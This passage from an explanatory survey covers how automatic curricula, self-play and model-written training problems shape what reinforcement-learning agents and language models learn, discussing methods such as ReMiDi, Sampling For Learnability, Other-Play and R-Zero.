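In the combined results, ACCEL's agents solved nearly all the held-out mazes, while PLR's solved less than 80 per cent. ACCEL also reached levels about as complex as those of POET, an earlier method that evolved levels together with a population of agents, using less than 0.05 per cent of POET's training experience. ACCEL trains a single agent for all levels, so it cannot cover a wide range of them by having different agents specialize.

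### When high regret teaches nothing

Regret compares the agent with a policy that suits one particular level, but the agent may not be able to tell which level it is in. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, illustrate the problem with two T-shaped mazes. The goal is on the left in one and on the right in the other, but the mazes look identical to the agent. It receives a reward of 1 for turning the correct way and -1 for turning the wrong way.

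Suppose the agent turns left with probability p. Its average reward in the left-hand maze is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, while the best policy for that maze earns 1. The regret is therefore

left-hand maze: 1 − (2p − 1) = 2(1 − p)

right-hand maze: 2p

An agent that always turns left has no regret in one maze and a regret of 2 in the other. The lowest possible maximum regret across the two mazes is 1, which the agent reaches by turning each way half the time.

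The designer can also choose ordinary mazes, which give a reward of at most 0.9 for reaching the goal and nothing for failing, so even an agent that never solves one has a regret of at most 0.9. A designer that maximizes regret therefore keeps choosing the T-mazes, each half the time, and never returns to the ordinary mazes, from which the agent could learn. Beukman and colleagues call this regret stagnation. The agent already has the smallest possible worst-case regret, so the guarantee holds even if the agent cannot find its way through an ordinary maze.

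A surprise-seeking agent gets stuck at the noisy TV in much the same way, because prediction error and regret both measure a gap without showing whether practice can close it. But that agent stays because it earns reward by watching the screen. An agent in the T-mazes earns nothing on average and is there because the designer put it there, so changing how strongly the agent seeks novelty would not help.

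Beukman and colleagues' remedy, ReMiDi, trains in rounds. The first round is ordinary regret-based training, which may settle on the T-mazes. ReMiDi then freezes the agent's behaviour for every sequence of observations that could occur in those levels. In the next round, the designer must choose levels that the agent can tell apart from the earlier ones, and the agent learns only what to do in the new situations. Later rounds repeat this with the remaining levels.

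If every round reaches equilibrium, the agent keeps its original worst-case guarantee and its regret on earlier levels does not change. Its largest regret on the remaining levels can fall but cannot rise. The agent may still do worse than the best possible on those levels, because some may begin with the same observations as a T-maze, and it must keep its old behaviour when it sees those observations.

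In one test, an agent had to pull the correct one of 64 levers. The designer could show the answer or hide it, and hiding it multiplied the rewards and penalties by ten. An agent can only guess when the answer is hidden, so its regret stays at about 19.7, compared with at most 2 when the answer is visible. A version of PLR that used the exact regret trained its agent almost entirely with the answer hidden. In that setting, its agent and ReMiDi's both chose correctly about once in 64 tries, the best possible rate. When the answer was visible, ReMiDi's agent was always right, while PLR's still failed.

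ReMiDi also did better on ordinary mazes when the designer could choose T-mazes. In a robotics test, the designer could give four simulated bodies either a walking task or the task of guessing an action they had no way of knowing. PLR mostly chose the guessing task, which is a distractor in the sense used in the first section. A simulated ant trained with PLR scored −50 at walking, compared with 257 under ReMiDi, and a two-legged walker scored 126, compared with 344. The PLR agents had not become specialists, because the guessing task taught them no skill in place of the walking practice they missed.

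Beukman and colleagues designed these tests to include regret that no agent could remove. They acknowledge that stagnation had seldom been a major problem in earlier benchmarks, partly because the usual estimates of regret are inaccurate and do not consistently select the levels where regret is highest. Better estimates could therefore make stagnation more common.

### Levels solved about half the time

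*No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) tested the accuracy of those estimates in a simulated navigation task in which a robot senses nearby obstacles with a laser. The test used 2,500 levels, spread evenly from those a trained agent never solved to those it always solved. Maximum Monte Carlo scores rose slightly with the agent's success rate, although true regret should fall as success rises. Positive value loss was somewhat better at picking out levels that the agent solved only sometimes, but it varied so much that many mastered levels also scored highly. Agents trained with such scores spend much of their time on levels they can already solve.

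Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the value function causes the error. A robot that senses only its immediate surroundings cannot predict its reward well, and both formulas depend on that prediction. Their analysis covers one agent in one environment, so the size of the error may differ with other agents or environments.

Their alternative needs no value function. If p is the agent's success rate on a level, then

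learnability = p × (1 − p)

The first factor is the chance that the agent will have a success to learn from, and the second is how much the agent can still improve. The table compares this score with true regret when the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure.

| Level | Success rate | True regret | Learnability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mastered | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Usually solved | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
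| Solved half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Seldom solved | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| Solvable but never solved | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The resulting method, Sampling For Learnability, regularly tries the current policy on thousands of random levels and stores those with the highest learnability scores. By default, half of each training batch comes from these stored levels and half from new random ones. In a fast simulator, the extra attempts take much less computing time than the updates to the agent.

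Rutherford and colleagues also changed the test by sampling 10,000 solvable levels, finding those on which each agent did worst, and running the agent on them again. In single-robot navigation, all the methods had similar success rates over the whole set, but agents trained with Sampling For Learnability did better on their worst levels. Their performance was more even across levels, which an average would have hidden. Sampling For Learnability also had the best worst-case results in two other environments and outperformed the other methods in navigation with four robots.

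An agent trained on exact regret did about as well in single-robot navigation when the designer could use only solvable levels. This suggests that the earlier methods did worse because they estimated regret inaccurately, not because they relied on regret. It also suggests that ignoring levels the agent never solves did little harm in this environment. That may not be true elsewhere, because the problems that widened the range of Yuan and colleagues' language model were ones it had never solved, all of which would have an estimated learnability of zero.

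Learnability does not solve the T-maze problem. An agent that guesses the turn succeeds half the time in each maze, which gives both mazes the highest possible score of 0.25. The score falls only if the agent settles on one direction, because it then always succeeds in one maze and always fails in the other. A success rate of one half can mean that the agent is halfway to mastering a level or that it is guessing. Tracking whether the rate rises with practice can distinguish the two, but a single measurement cannot.

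### Mistaken beliefs about what is common

A designer can also mislead an agent about how common a condition is. *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a self-driving car that cannot see ice on the road. If the designer often chooses icy roads because they are difficult, the car may learn to drive slowly in fair weather, as if ice were common, even though its driving skill may be fine. Choosing some conditions more often does no harm when the agent can see which one it is in, because it can then learn the right action for each.

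One of their experiments allows the cost to be worked out. An agent passes through several rooms and then chooses between an apple and a banana, only one of which earns a reward. The apple pays 3 when it is correct and the banana pays 10. In the real world, the apple is correct 70 per cent of the time, so the average rewards are

always apple: 0.7 × 3 = 2.1

always banana: 0.3 × 10 = 3.0

The agent should choose the banana. But if the designer selects levels in which the apple is correct 85 per cent of the time, the apple earns an average of 0.85 × 3 = 2.55 during training and the banana 0.15 × 10 = 1.5. The agent therefore learns to choose the apple, and outside training it earns 2.1 instead of 3.0, a loss of 30 per cent. In the actual experiment, the regret-based designer kept switching the correct fruit to keep regret high, and its agent did worse than one trained on random levels.

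The simplest correction lets the designer choose the rooms but draws the correct fruit at its real frequency. This worked well in the fruit task, but on the road it would leave the car with very little practice on ice. Jiang and colleagues' method, SAMPLR, lets the designer choose icy tracks but trains the agent on outcomes from a second simulator. At each step, this simulator copies the car's exact position and speed, redraws the ice with the probability implied by real-world frequencies and the drive so far, and carries out the agent's action. The agent therefore practices in difficult situations without learning that they are common.

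The agents trained on tracks that were about 6 per cent icy on average and were then tested on Formula One tracks. The table gives their average scores over ten runs.

| Ice on the test track | Random levels | PLR | PLR with ice at its real rate | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the real world | 581 | 543 | 618 | 616 |
| 20% | 332 | 323 | 363 | 393 |
| 40% | 95 | 43 | 75 | 195 |
| 60% | −76 | −115 | −79 | −1 |

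SAMPLR kept its performance under normal conditions and lost less as the ice increased. Uncorrected PLR did worst in every row, but for the opposite reason to the one in the opening example. It gave its agents less ice than random selection did, probably because cars earn more reward on dry tracks and regret grows with the reward available. A designer's bias can therefore be hard to predict. To correct it, developers must know the real frequencies and have a simulator they can reset to any state.

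### Newer estimates and larger sets of levels

Researchers are still looking for a better score. *TRACED* (2025) still starts from the observation that methods must use stand-ins for regret. In *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) find that current estimates miss challenging levels and that the problem grows with the size of the environment. They combine a new estimate with a generator that gets more frequent feedback as it builds a level. The combination consistently beat existing methods, particularly in larger environments. This is encouraging for breadth, but a record of agents still gaining new skills late in training would be stronger evidence than beating another designer.

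Recent work applies the half-solved criterion in new settings. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) uses learnability to select levels, and *DÉJÀQ* (Röpke, Coward and colleagues, 2026) uses it to select school mathematics problems. *DÉJÀQ* combines the score with ACCEL's method of editing earlier levels. A language model rewrites problems by changing the setting, adding irrelevant details or altering the mathematics, and the system keeps new versions that the model being trained solves some of the time. With a 7-billion-parameter model, this worked substantially better than ordinary training or selection by learnability without rewriting. The improvement extended to kinds of problems outside the training set.

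Röpke and colleagues expect badly formed problems to score poorly and drop out, but ambiguous ones might remain. In one of their examples, a fog bank crosses a city 72 miles wide while its speed falls uniformly from a quarter to an eighth of a mile per minute. The recorded answer is 384 minutes, which is correct if the speed falls evenly over time. If it falls evenly over distance, the crossing takes about 399 minutes. A model that alternated between the two readings would give the recorded answer about half the time, so the problem would look highly learnable even though a model would learn little mathematics from it.

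Pappalardo and colleagues' comparison with learning progress showed that the half-solved criterion is not always the best guide to breadth either. Any designer is also limited to the settings that developers leave open. Jiang and colleagues noted in 2021 that agents cannot be expected to cope with new environments that those settings do not adequately represent. For example, a designer that varies only the walls of a maze can make an agent better at mazes, but it cannot add a different kind of task.

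## Opponents and competitors as a source of tasks

Unlike an automatic designer, an opponent can set new tasks without changing the environment, because each strategy it adopts changes what the agent must do to win. In self-play, the opponent is a copy of the agent, so it improves as the agent does.

### Why self-play keeps pace with the agent

Ignoring draws, an agent that plays an even game against an exact copy of itself wins half the time. Its success rate p is therefore 0.5, where learnability, p × (1 − p), is highest. A beginner who played only grandmasters would have almost no wins to learn from. In self-play, the opponent is as skilled as the agent at every stage, and nobody has to estimate how hard each game will be.

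If this process settles, the two copies reach an equilibrium. In a fair game where one player's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy at least breaks even on average against any opponent, so an agent that reached one would be broadly competent within the game. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, credit self-play with producing superhuman programs for chess, Go and poker.

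When an agent trains against a copy of itself, training may not converge, and the copy shares the agent's habits as well as its strength. If the agent never tries a certain kind of attack, neither does its opponent, so the agent gets no practice defending against it. The win rate against a copy also stays at one half whether or not the agent is improving, so researchers need outside opponents to find out what it has learned.

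### Strategies that beat each other in a circle

In rock-paper-scissors, if an agent training against a copy of itself usually plays rock, the copy learns to play paper. The next version learns scissors, and the one after that learns rock again. Each version beats the one before it, but the fourth is no better than the first. The agent practises all three moves over the course of training, but at any point an opponent can beat it by repeating a single move.

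A common remedy is to keep past versions as opponents. Suppose the agent has played rock and then paper, and that a win counts 1 and a loss −1. Against an equal mix of those two versions, the average payoffs are

rock: (0 − 1)/2 = −0.5

paper: (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5

scissors: (−1 + 1)/2 = 0

In rock-paper-scissors, if an agent's first version plays rock and its second plays paper, scissors is the best reply to the second version alone, but paper is the best reply to both. If each new version is the best reply to the whole history, each move's share of that history approaches one third. No opponent can exploit that mix, though any single version is still easy to beat.

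DeepMind's AlphaStar, a 2019 program for the strategy game StarCraft II, used a league of opponents to deal with such cycles. Its main agents played current and past members of the league, and played more often against those they struggled to beat. Other agents, called exploiters, trained to find weaknesses in the main agents or in the league as a whole. DeepMind regularly added frozen copies of the agents to the league, so the main agents had to keep beating old strategies. The final agents were rated above 99.8 per cent of officially ranked human players.

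An AlphaStar exploiter can succeed with one surprise attack, even if it would lose to most other opponents. DeepMind assigned the agents' roles, so exploiters are narrow because of the opponents chosen for them, not because of an early strength. AlphaStar's agents also began by imitating human games, so they had a range of strategies before they played one another.

### Private conventions

In a cooperative game, an agent that trains with a copy of itself can learn conventions that fail with other partners. Suppose two players each pull a left or a right lever and score a point if they choose the same one. If the agent's copy pulls left with probability 0.55, pulling left scores 0.55 points on average and pulling right scores 0.45, so the agent learns to pull left more often. Its copy does the same, which increases the advantage of pulling left. Another agent that starts out pulling left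 with probability 0.45 learns to pull right by the same process. Each agent ends up scoring every time with its own copy but never with the other agent.

Hu and colleagues found the same problem in Hanabi, a card game in which players work together to build a stack of cards in each of five colours. Players see each other's cards but not their own, and they can give only a few hints about colour or number. The researchers trained 12 agents with one self-play method, using four network designs and three random starting points for each. The agents averaged 23.97 out of a possible 25 points with their training partners, but only 2.52 with one another. For example, one agent hinted at a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", while another took the same hint to mean "play your second card".

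These conventions nearly meet the three conditions for a true analogue to niche-picking. A small initial difference changes what earns reward, training increases the difference, and the difference lasts because an agent that changes its convention alone loses points. But the difference starts by accident rather than from a disposition, and the agent learns a code that unfamiliar partners cannot interpret rather than becoming more skilled at one part of the game.

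Hu and colleagues' remedy, Other-Play, prevents the agent from relying on arbitrary labels. In their example, two players each choose one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Ordinary self-play settles on one of the nine, but separately trained agents choose the same one only about once in nine games, so they average 0.11 points. Other-Play shuffles the labels of the nine equivalent levers separately for each player during training. The players then cannot coordinate on any of the nine, so the agent learns to choose the 0.9 lever, the only one both players can identify.

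In Hanabi, Other-Play shuffles the colours. The table gives average scores with and without it. Some agents were also trained to predict whether each of their own cards could be played, could be discarded, or neither.

| Training method | With training partner | With separately trained agents |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with the extra task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
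| Self-play with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The scores with training partners are almost identical, so they do not reveal the problem. Hu and colleagues also asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. People averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The self-play agent had scored 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random starting points, so its score with similar agents was a poor guide to how well it would play with people. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) pairs Other-Play agents that differ in their implementation details as well as their random starting points.

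Other-Play must be told which labels are interchangeable, and it does not rule out every private code. One agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", which shuffling the colours cannot prevent. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) describes a later method that can train agents to use no conventions. In three-player Hanabi, these agents scored 20.52 with themselves and 20.41 with separately trained partners. Other-Play agents scored higher with themselves (23.98) but lower with separately trained partners (17.36).

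### Positions that self-play seldom reaches

Self-play can leave large gaps in a player's skill even in a competitive game like Go, where there is no partner with whom to form a private code. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs to beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. Their programs won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo running at superhuman settings. They won by leading KataGo into serious blunders, not by playing Go well. The same approach worked against other superhuman programs, and human experts could repeat it without a computer's help.

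In most of the reliable attacks, KataGo misjudges the safety of a group of stones that forms a ring. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three repairs. In the simplest, KataGo's developer started a small share of self-play games from positions that contained this pattern. The repaired program never lost to the original attacker, but after more training the attacker won 92 per cent of games, using 8 per cent as much computation as the defence.

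Tseng and colleagues next ran nine rounds in which an attacker looked for a weakness and KataGo trained against it. The final version usually beat every earlier attacker, but a new attacker, trained with less than 5 per cent as much computation, won 81 per cent of games against it. More search before each move made KataGo harder to beat, though the last attacker from the nine rounds still won 42 per cent of games when KataGo searched very deeply.

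The remaining repair replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a different one, and the new program had the same weakness. Tseng and colleagues therefore suspect that self-play causes the weakness, because an opponent with the same strength and way of reasoning may discourage exploration. A direct test would require an equally strong program trained without self-play, and they did not run one. Missing experience is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the repaired programs had practised many games with the ring pattern and still failed on variations that amateurs handle easily.

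The programs learned to beat each attack they trained against, so the original weakness was not a limit on what they could learn. They are unusual specialists by the definition in the first section, because they are far stronger than people against ordinary play but weak in a few situations that such play seldom produces.

### When one agent sets goals for another

In asymmetric self-play, one agent sets goals and another tries to reach them. Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*, call the two agents Alice and Bob. Alice acts for a while and then stops. Bob must either undo what Alice did or start from the same place and reach the same result. The rewards are

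Bob's reward = −γ × t_B

Alice's reward = γ × max(0, t_B − t_A)

where t_A and t_B are the numbers of steps each agent takes and γ adjusts the size of the rewards. If Bob fails, t_B is all the time that Alice left.

Suppose γ is 1 and the two agents share 80 steps. If Bob fails a task that took Alice 5 steps, Alice earns 75 − 5 = 70. If he fails a task that took her 20 steps, she earns 60 − 20 = 40. Once Bob can do a task as quickly as Alice, it earns her nothing. Alice therefore does best by finding the shortest tasks that Bob cannot yet complete.

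In a maze with a light switch, a key and a door, Alice at first set tasks that involved one object, then two, then three. An Alice that acted at random never used more than one object. Practising Alice's tasks helped Bob learn to reach a flag in the same maze much faster than he did when trained on the flag alone. Sukhbaatar and colleagues argue that in a simple world with a limited number of states, the two agents can be at equilibrium only if Bob can get from any state to any other by the fastest route.

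The argument depends on Alice being able to switch freely to any task that would bring more reward, but training changes a policy in small steps. In one run with a simulated swimming worm, Alice came to prefer one direction and mostly taught Bob to swim that way. Sukhbaatar and colleagues explain that Alice's reward favours the single task Bob finds hardest over the full range of tasks he finds hard. If Alice has stopped proposing a task, Bob gets no practice at it, and Alice gets no evidence that it would bring more reward. The researchers suggest using several Alices and discouraging them from adopting the same policy.

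Plappert, Sampedro and colleagues at OpenAI applied the idea to a simulated robot arm in *Asymmetric self-play for automatic goal discovery in robotic manipulation* (2021). Alice moved objects around a table, and Bob had to reproduce the arrangement from the same starting position. Alice lost 3 points for putting objects outside a marked area. A valid goal earned her 6 points if Bob failed but only 1 if he succeeded, which gave her a reason to move on from goals he had mastered.

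None of these rewards directly encourages variety, so it has to come from other parts of the design. Each episode began with randomly placed objects, and a goal that suits one set of objects may be impossible with another. Alice could set up to five goals in a row, each building on the previous arrangement. In a fifth of games, each agent played a past version of the other, which kept older kinds of challenge in the curriculum.

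Bob could also learn from goals he had never reached. Alice had just reached these goals, so each had at least one solution, and Bob trained on Alice's moves whenever he failed. He could therefore learn solvable tasks that methods based on learning progress or learnability would have skipped. After this training, Bob could set a table, stack blocks and solve simple puzzles, although none of these tests had been a training goal.

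Plappert and colleagues describe the goals as diverse and free of human priors (built-in assumptions about which goals are worth learning), but people chose the objects, the marked area and the penalty for leaving it. *Unsupervised Skill Discovery for Robotic Manipulation through Automatic Task Generation* (2024) points out that developers can use such penalties to steer which kinds of goals Alice sets. When language models write problems for one another, a proposer takes Alice's place but, unlike Alice, does not have to solve a problem before setting it.

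### When only the winner learns

Several learners that share an environment can divide it among themselves. Li (2026), in *Emergent Specialization in Learner Populations*, studied eight identical learners in an environment that switched between conditions, or regimes, such as rising, falling, sideways and volatile markets. In each of 500 rounds, all eight faced the same regime and chose among five prediction methods. Only the learner with the best score changed. It became more confident in its method for that regime, and its preference α for the regime rose:

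α ← α + 0.1 × (1 − α)

The program then rescaled the winner's preferences to add up to 1. Li measured specialization with an entropy-based index that is 0 when a learner prefers all regimes equally and 1 when it prefers only one.

Every learner started at 0, and luck decided the early rounds. A learner that won in a rising market learned more about which methods work there, which made it more likely to win the next time the market rose. Li follows four learners individually, and each ended up preferring a different regime. Li lists their final indexes as between 0.58 and 0.71, but Li's formula gives only 0.40 to 0.52 for the preferences reported.

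The table compares average indexes over six real datasets, including cryptocurrency prices and weather records. The bonus raised a learner's score in its favourite regime by up to 30 per cent, depending on how strong the preference was.

| Condition | Average specialization index |
|---|---|
| Learners choose methods at random | 0.13 |
| Competition without the bonus | 0.33 |
| Competition with the bonus | 0.75 |

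About two thirds of the rise above the random control therefore depends on a bonus that directly rewards existing preferences. Li still concludes that competition alone is enough to produce specialists, because the index is well above 0.13 even without the bonus.

Even without the bonus, much of the divergence follows from the update rule. A learner's preferences record where it has won, and without the bonus they don't affect its behavior. Losers learn nothing, so they cannot catch up with the winner. Li considers excluding losers from learning essential, because softer competition would let each learner spread itself across regimes. A control in which all eight learners updated after every round would show what competition contributes by itself.

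The learners also never choose a regime, because they all face whichever one comes up. Li's proof that identical learners are unstable assumes that one of them can move to a less crowded regime, which the experiment does not allow. The process is closer to the evocative form of gene-environment correlation than to niche-picking, because early success determines which learner gets to learn more.

In *Self-Emergence Agent Architecture* (Liu, 2026), the update rule accounts for the divergence even more directly. Five identical simulated agents each follow their own random series of experiences, and a mental state that suits an agent's experiences becomes more likely to recur. The agents do not influence one another, so competition plays no part. They developed different dominant states in 30 runs, but not when Liu switched off the reinforcing update. These differences lasted only while the environment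 rewarded them. When Liu reversed the reward for each agent's dominant state, all 150 agents switched to another, half of them within about 152 steps.

### When learning favours generalists

Competition does not always produce specialists. *How intelligence can change the course of evolution* (Bennati, Aguilar and Helbing, 2017) simulated animals that inherited an aptitude for finding two kinds of food, where a higher aptitude for one meant a lower aptitude for the other. The supply of each food changed with the seasons. Animals that could not learn evolved into two groups of specialists, one for each food, while animals that could adjust their skills during their lives evolved an intermediate aptitude.

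A version of their mathematical model shows why. Let a be the inherited aptitude for one food, 1 − a the aptitude for the other, and δ the amount by which learning can raise either skill. If the foods are equally common, success depends on the square of skill, and learning costs nothing, fitness is

½ × min(1, a + δ)² + ½ × min(1, 1 − a + δ)²

| Ability to learn | Specialist (a = 1) | Generalist (a = 0.5) |
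|---|---|---|
| None (δ = 0) | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Substantial (δ = 0.5) | 0.63 | 1.00 |

Bennati and colleagues built a trade-off between skill at finding one food and skill at finding another into their model, but whether specialists or generalists evolved depended on learning speed. Without learning, it is better to be excellent at finding one food than mediocre at finding both. An animal that learns fast enough for the length of the seasons can start in the middle and become excellent at either when the season changes. Evolution set the starting aptitude, so the result concerns what learners inherit rather than what they choose to practise.

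### Division of labour without a reward for difference

In *Predicting Multi-Agent Specialization via Task Parallelizability* (2025), Mieczkowski, Mon-Williams and colleagues studied specialization without building it into the update rule. They trained pairs of agents to make soup in simulated kitchens based on the game Overcooked. Both agents earned the same reward for the soups they delivered and nothing for behaving differently. In a kitchen with two pots, each agent can make its own soup from start to finish. With only one pot or a narrow passage, the agents may do better if one brings ingredients while the other serves.

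Mieczkowski and colleagues predict specialization from how much faster two agents would be if both did the whole task in parallel:

speed-up = 1 / (sum of fᵢ / sᵢ over all subtasks)

Here fᵢ is the share of time a subtask takes, and sᵢ is 2 if both agents can do it at once and 1 if they cannot. If half the work allows only one agent at a time, the speed-up is 1/(0.5/1 + 0.5/2) = 1.33. With no bottlenecks, the speed-up is 2, and generalists should do well.

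Across 3,200 kitchens, the correlation between predicted speed-up and specialization was −0.49. Specialization measures how much the two agents' mixes of actions differed, from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common). In a smaller experiment with kitchens of equal size, the correlation was −0.67. The number of pots had a particularly strong effect. The layout of the task can therefore produce specialists even when the agents are not rewarded for specializing.

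Apart from the effect of layout, agents specialized more as the number of possible situations grew, even where generalists would have been faster, perhaps because an agent with fewer subtasks has less to explore. The researchers analysed only the best-performing of several training runs for each kitchen, so their results show which arrangements succeeded but give little evidence of how often identical pairs end up with different arrangements.

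### A market of agents

In a market, agents compete for the right to act but depend on one another to complete a task. In *Economy of Minds*, Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) built a market of language-model agents that differ only in their written instructions. At each step, the agents that judge themselves suited to the situation enter an auction, each with a fixed bid. The winner pays its bid to the agent that acted before it and keeps any reward that its action earns. For example, if one agent finds a useful document and the next bids 2 and earns 10 by answering the question, the first receives 2 and the second has a net gain of 8. The system removes agents that run out of money and creates new ones by revising the instructions of rich and bankrupt agents.

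Much of the division of labour is present from the start. For questions about company finances, Qi and colleagues gave each agent only one of four tools. For mathematics, they began with separate planners, executors and checkers, each limited to short answers. Competition in the market then determined which of these specialists survived and how their instructions changed. On the finance questions, the full system averaged 52.5 per cent correct, compared with 45 per cent for a single agent with all the tools. Removing the auctions lowered the system's average to 48 per cent, while no longer replacing failed agents lowered it to 26 per cent, so replacement mattered more than bidding.

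The headline mathematics result of 57.0 per cent is from the best run. The average was 43.9 per cent, below the 51.9 per cent of a single unrestricted agent.

Qi and colleagues also added a generalist with access to all four finance tools, to see whether it would take over. Its descendants multiplied briefly, then fell back to one agent, while some kinds of specialist grew to between five and eight agents. The specialists' instructions had become precise rules for narrow jobs, while the generalist's had become long and diffuse. All the agents run on the same language model, whose weights never change, so practice at one job cannot damage the model's ability to do another. Specialization in this market consists of differences between the agents' instructions and the selection of instructions that earn enough to survive.

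## Language models that write their own training problems

Unlike Alice in asymmetric self-play, a language model that writes training problems can write one that has no answer. A system that trains on model-written problems therefore needs a way to decide which answers count as correct.

### One round of R-Zero

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training loop that uses no problems or answers from people. It starts with two copies of the same base model. One is trained as the proposer and the other as the solver, and each keeps its own weights.

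At the start of a round, the solver's weights stay fixed while the proposer trains. The proposer writes competition-style mathematics problems, and the solver answers each of them ten times. If p is the share of answers that match the most common one, the proposer's reward is

r = max(0, 1 − 2|p − ½| − s)

where s is the share of the current batch that belongs to the same group of similarly worded problems. Leaving s aside, a problem earns 0 if all ten answers agree, 0.6 if seven agree and 1 if five agree. A problem in the wrong format earns 0.

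After five updates, the proposer's weights stay fixed while it writes 8,000 new problems. The solver again answers each one ten times. The system keeps the problems where the most common answer appears three to seven times, and records that answer as correct. The solver then trains on these problems for 15 updates, with a reward of 1 for the recorded answer and 0 for any other. The next round begins with the improved solver.

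Huang and colleagues justify a peak at one half with p × (1 − p), the same formula as Rutherford and colleagues' learnability score. In R-Zero, however, p measures agreement rather than success.

### Why an unclear problem can earn the full reward

The answer to "How many months have 28 days?" is 12 if every month with at least 28 days counts, and 1 if only February does. A solver that alternates between the two readings gives each answer five times in ten. The table compares this question with two sound problems, again leaving out the penalty for similar wording.

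| Problem | The solver's ten answers | Reward | Recorded answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 5 correct, 5 different mistakes | 1 | Correct |
| Ambiguous | 5 for each reading | 1 | Either reading |
| Sound, with a tempting mistake | 3 correct, 5 with the same mistake, 2 others | 1 | Wrong |

All three problems earn the proposer the full reward and pass the difficulty filter, but only the first gives the solver reliable practice. Training on the third makes the solver more likely to repeat its mistake and less likely to answer correctly.

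Ambiguous problems can therefore act as noise, but unlike a noisy TV they can become predictable, because the solver trains on whichever reading the system records. Once the solver answers according to that reading every time, p rises to 1 and the proposer gets no reward for the problem, so it has to find another ambiguity. The solver has then learned a convention about wording, much like the private codes in Hanabi, without learning any mathematics.

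A stricter filter can remove some of these problems. Wei, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Practice*, keep a problem only if its most common answer also has a clear lead over the runner-up. This filter would keep the first problem in the table, where the lead is 5 to 1, and drop the second. The third has a lead of at least 5 to 3, so the result depends on how large a lead the filter requires. However, no filter based only on votes can distinguish a widely shared mistake from a correct answer.

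### Early gains and worsening answers

Over three rounds, R-Zero raised the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, from 42.6 to 49.1 per cent on seven mathematics tests. The 8-billion-parameter version improved from 49.2 to 54.7 per cent. Two models from another family gained two to three points. Practice on mathematics also improved results on tests of general reasoning.

Training the proposer accounted for much of the gain. The 4-billion-parameter solver reached only about 45 per cent with problems from an untrained proposer. It reached 45.8 per cent without the penalty for similar wording, and 47.4 per cent without the difficulty filter.

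The recorded answers became less accurate as training continued. Huang and colleagues took 200 problems from each round and treated answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o as correct. The recorded answers matched these on 79 per cent of problems in the first round, 69 per cent in the second and 63 per cent in the third. The problems also got harder. The first-round solver answered 59 per cent of first-round problems correctly, but only 47 per cent of third-round ones. Majority votes are less reliable on harder problems, so by raising the difficulty, the proposer also made the solver's training data worse.

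GPT-4o makes mistakes too, so the exact percentages are uncertain. A separate check with Google's Gemini gave lower figures but also showed a decline, from 71 per cent in the first round to 49 per cent in the third and 42 per cent in a fourth.

The solver's scores eventually fell too. In the fourth round, the 4-billion-parameter model's average dropped from 49.1 to 46.5 per cent. *R-Diverse* reports a five-round run of R-Zero in which that model ended at 42.9 per cent, almost exactly where it had started. The 8-billion-parameter model declined less, to 53.1 per cent. A 0.6-billion-parameter model had peaked after the first round.

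Huang and colleagues doubt that wrong answers alone cause the decline. The smallest model began to get worse when 71 per cent of its recorded answers were right, while the 4-billion-parameter model kept improving until only 49 per cent were. However, errors may harm small models more, so comparing sizes cannot rule out wrong answers as the main cause. A better test would be to train two copies of one solver on the same late problems, one with the recorded answers and the other with corrected ones.

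The researchers also tried using one set of weights for both roles. That model's performance peaked after the first round, and by the third only 33 per cent of its recorded answers were right. They suspect a model is overconfident about problems it wrote itself.

### Letting a program supply the answer

A single model can both propose and solve problems more safely if it does not also decide which answers are correct. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), the proposer writes a short Python program and an input, and the system runs the program to find the output. The solver must then predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits a set of examples.

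The system accepts a program only if it runs without errors, avoids certain risky packages and gives the same output when run twice. The last condition is meant to exclude random programs. It would reject almost any program that prints a random number from a large range, but a simulated coin toss would still pass half the time.

If q is the solver's success rate, the proposer's reward is 1 − q, or 0 if q is 0 or 1. The proposer therefore gets 0.9 for a problem that the solver gets right once in ten attempts, so this reward favours harder problems than R-Zero's does. Zhao and colleagues also show the proposer some of its earlier problems and ask it for something different.

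A 7-billion-parameter model designed for coding trained only on problems about programs, yet it improved more in mathematics (from 23.9 to 39.1 per cent on six tests) than in coding (from 56.6 to 61.6 per cent on three tests). Averaged over the two subjects, the gain grew with model size, from 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters to about 10 at 7 billion and 13 at 14 billion. Llama-3.1-8B, from a different family, gained only 3.2 points. Training on one narrow kind of problem can therefore produce fairly general improvement.

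### Screening problems and scoring answers

Absolute Zero both screens its problems and scores answers against the true output. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) varied the screening and the scoring separately. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base to predict the output of programs it had written. In some runs they rewarded answers that matched the true output, and in others they rewarded answers that agreed with the model's other answers to the same problem. When the screen was on, it admitted only programs that ran and gave the same output twice.

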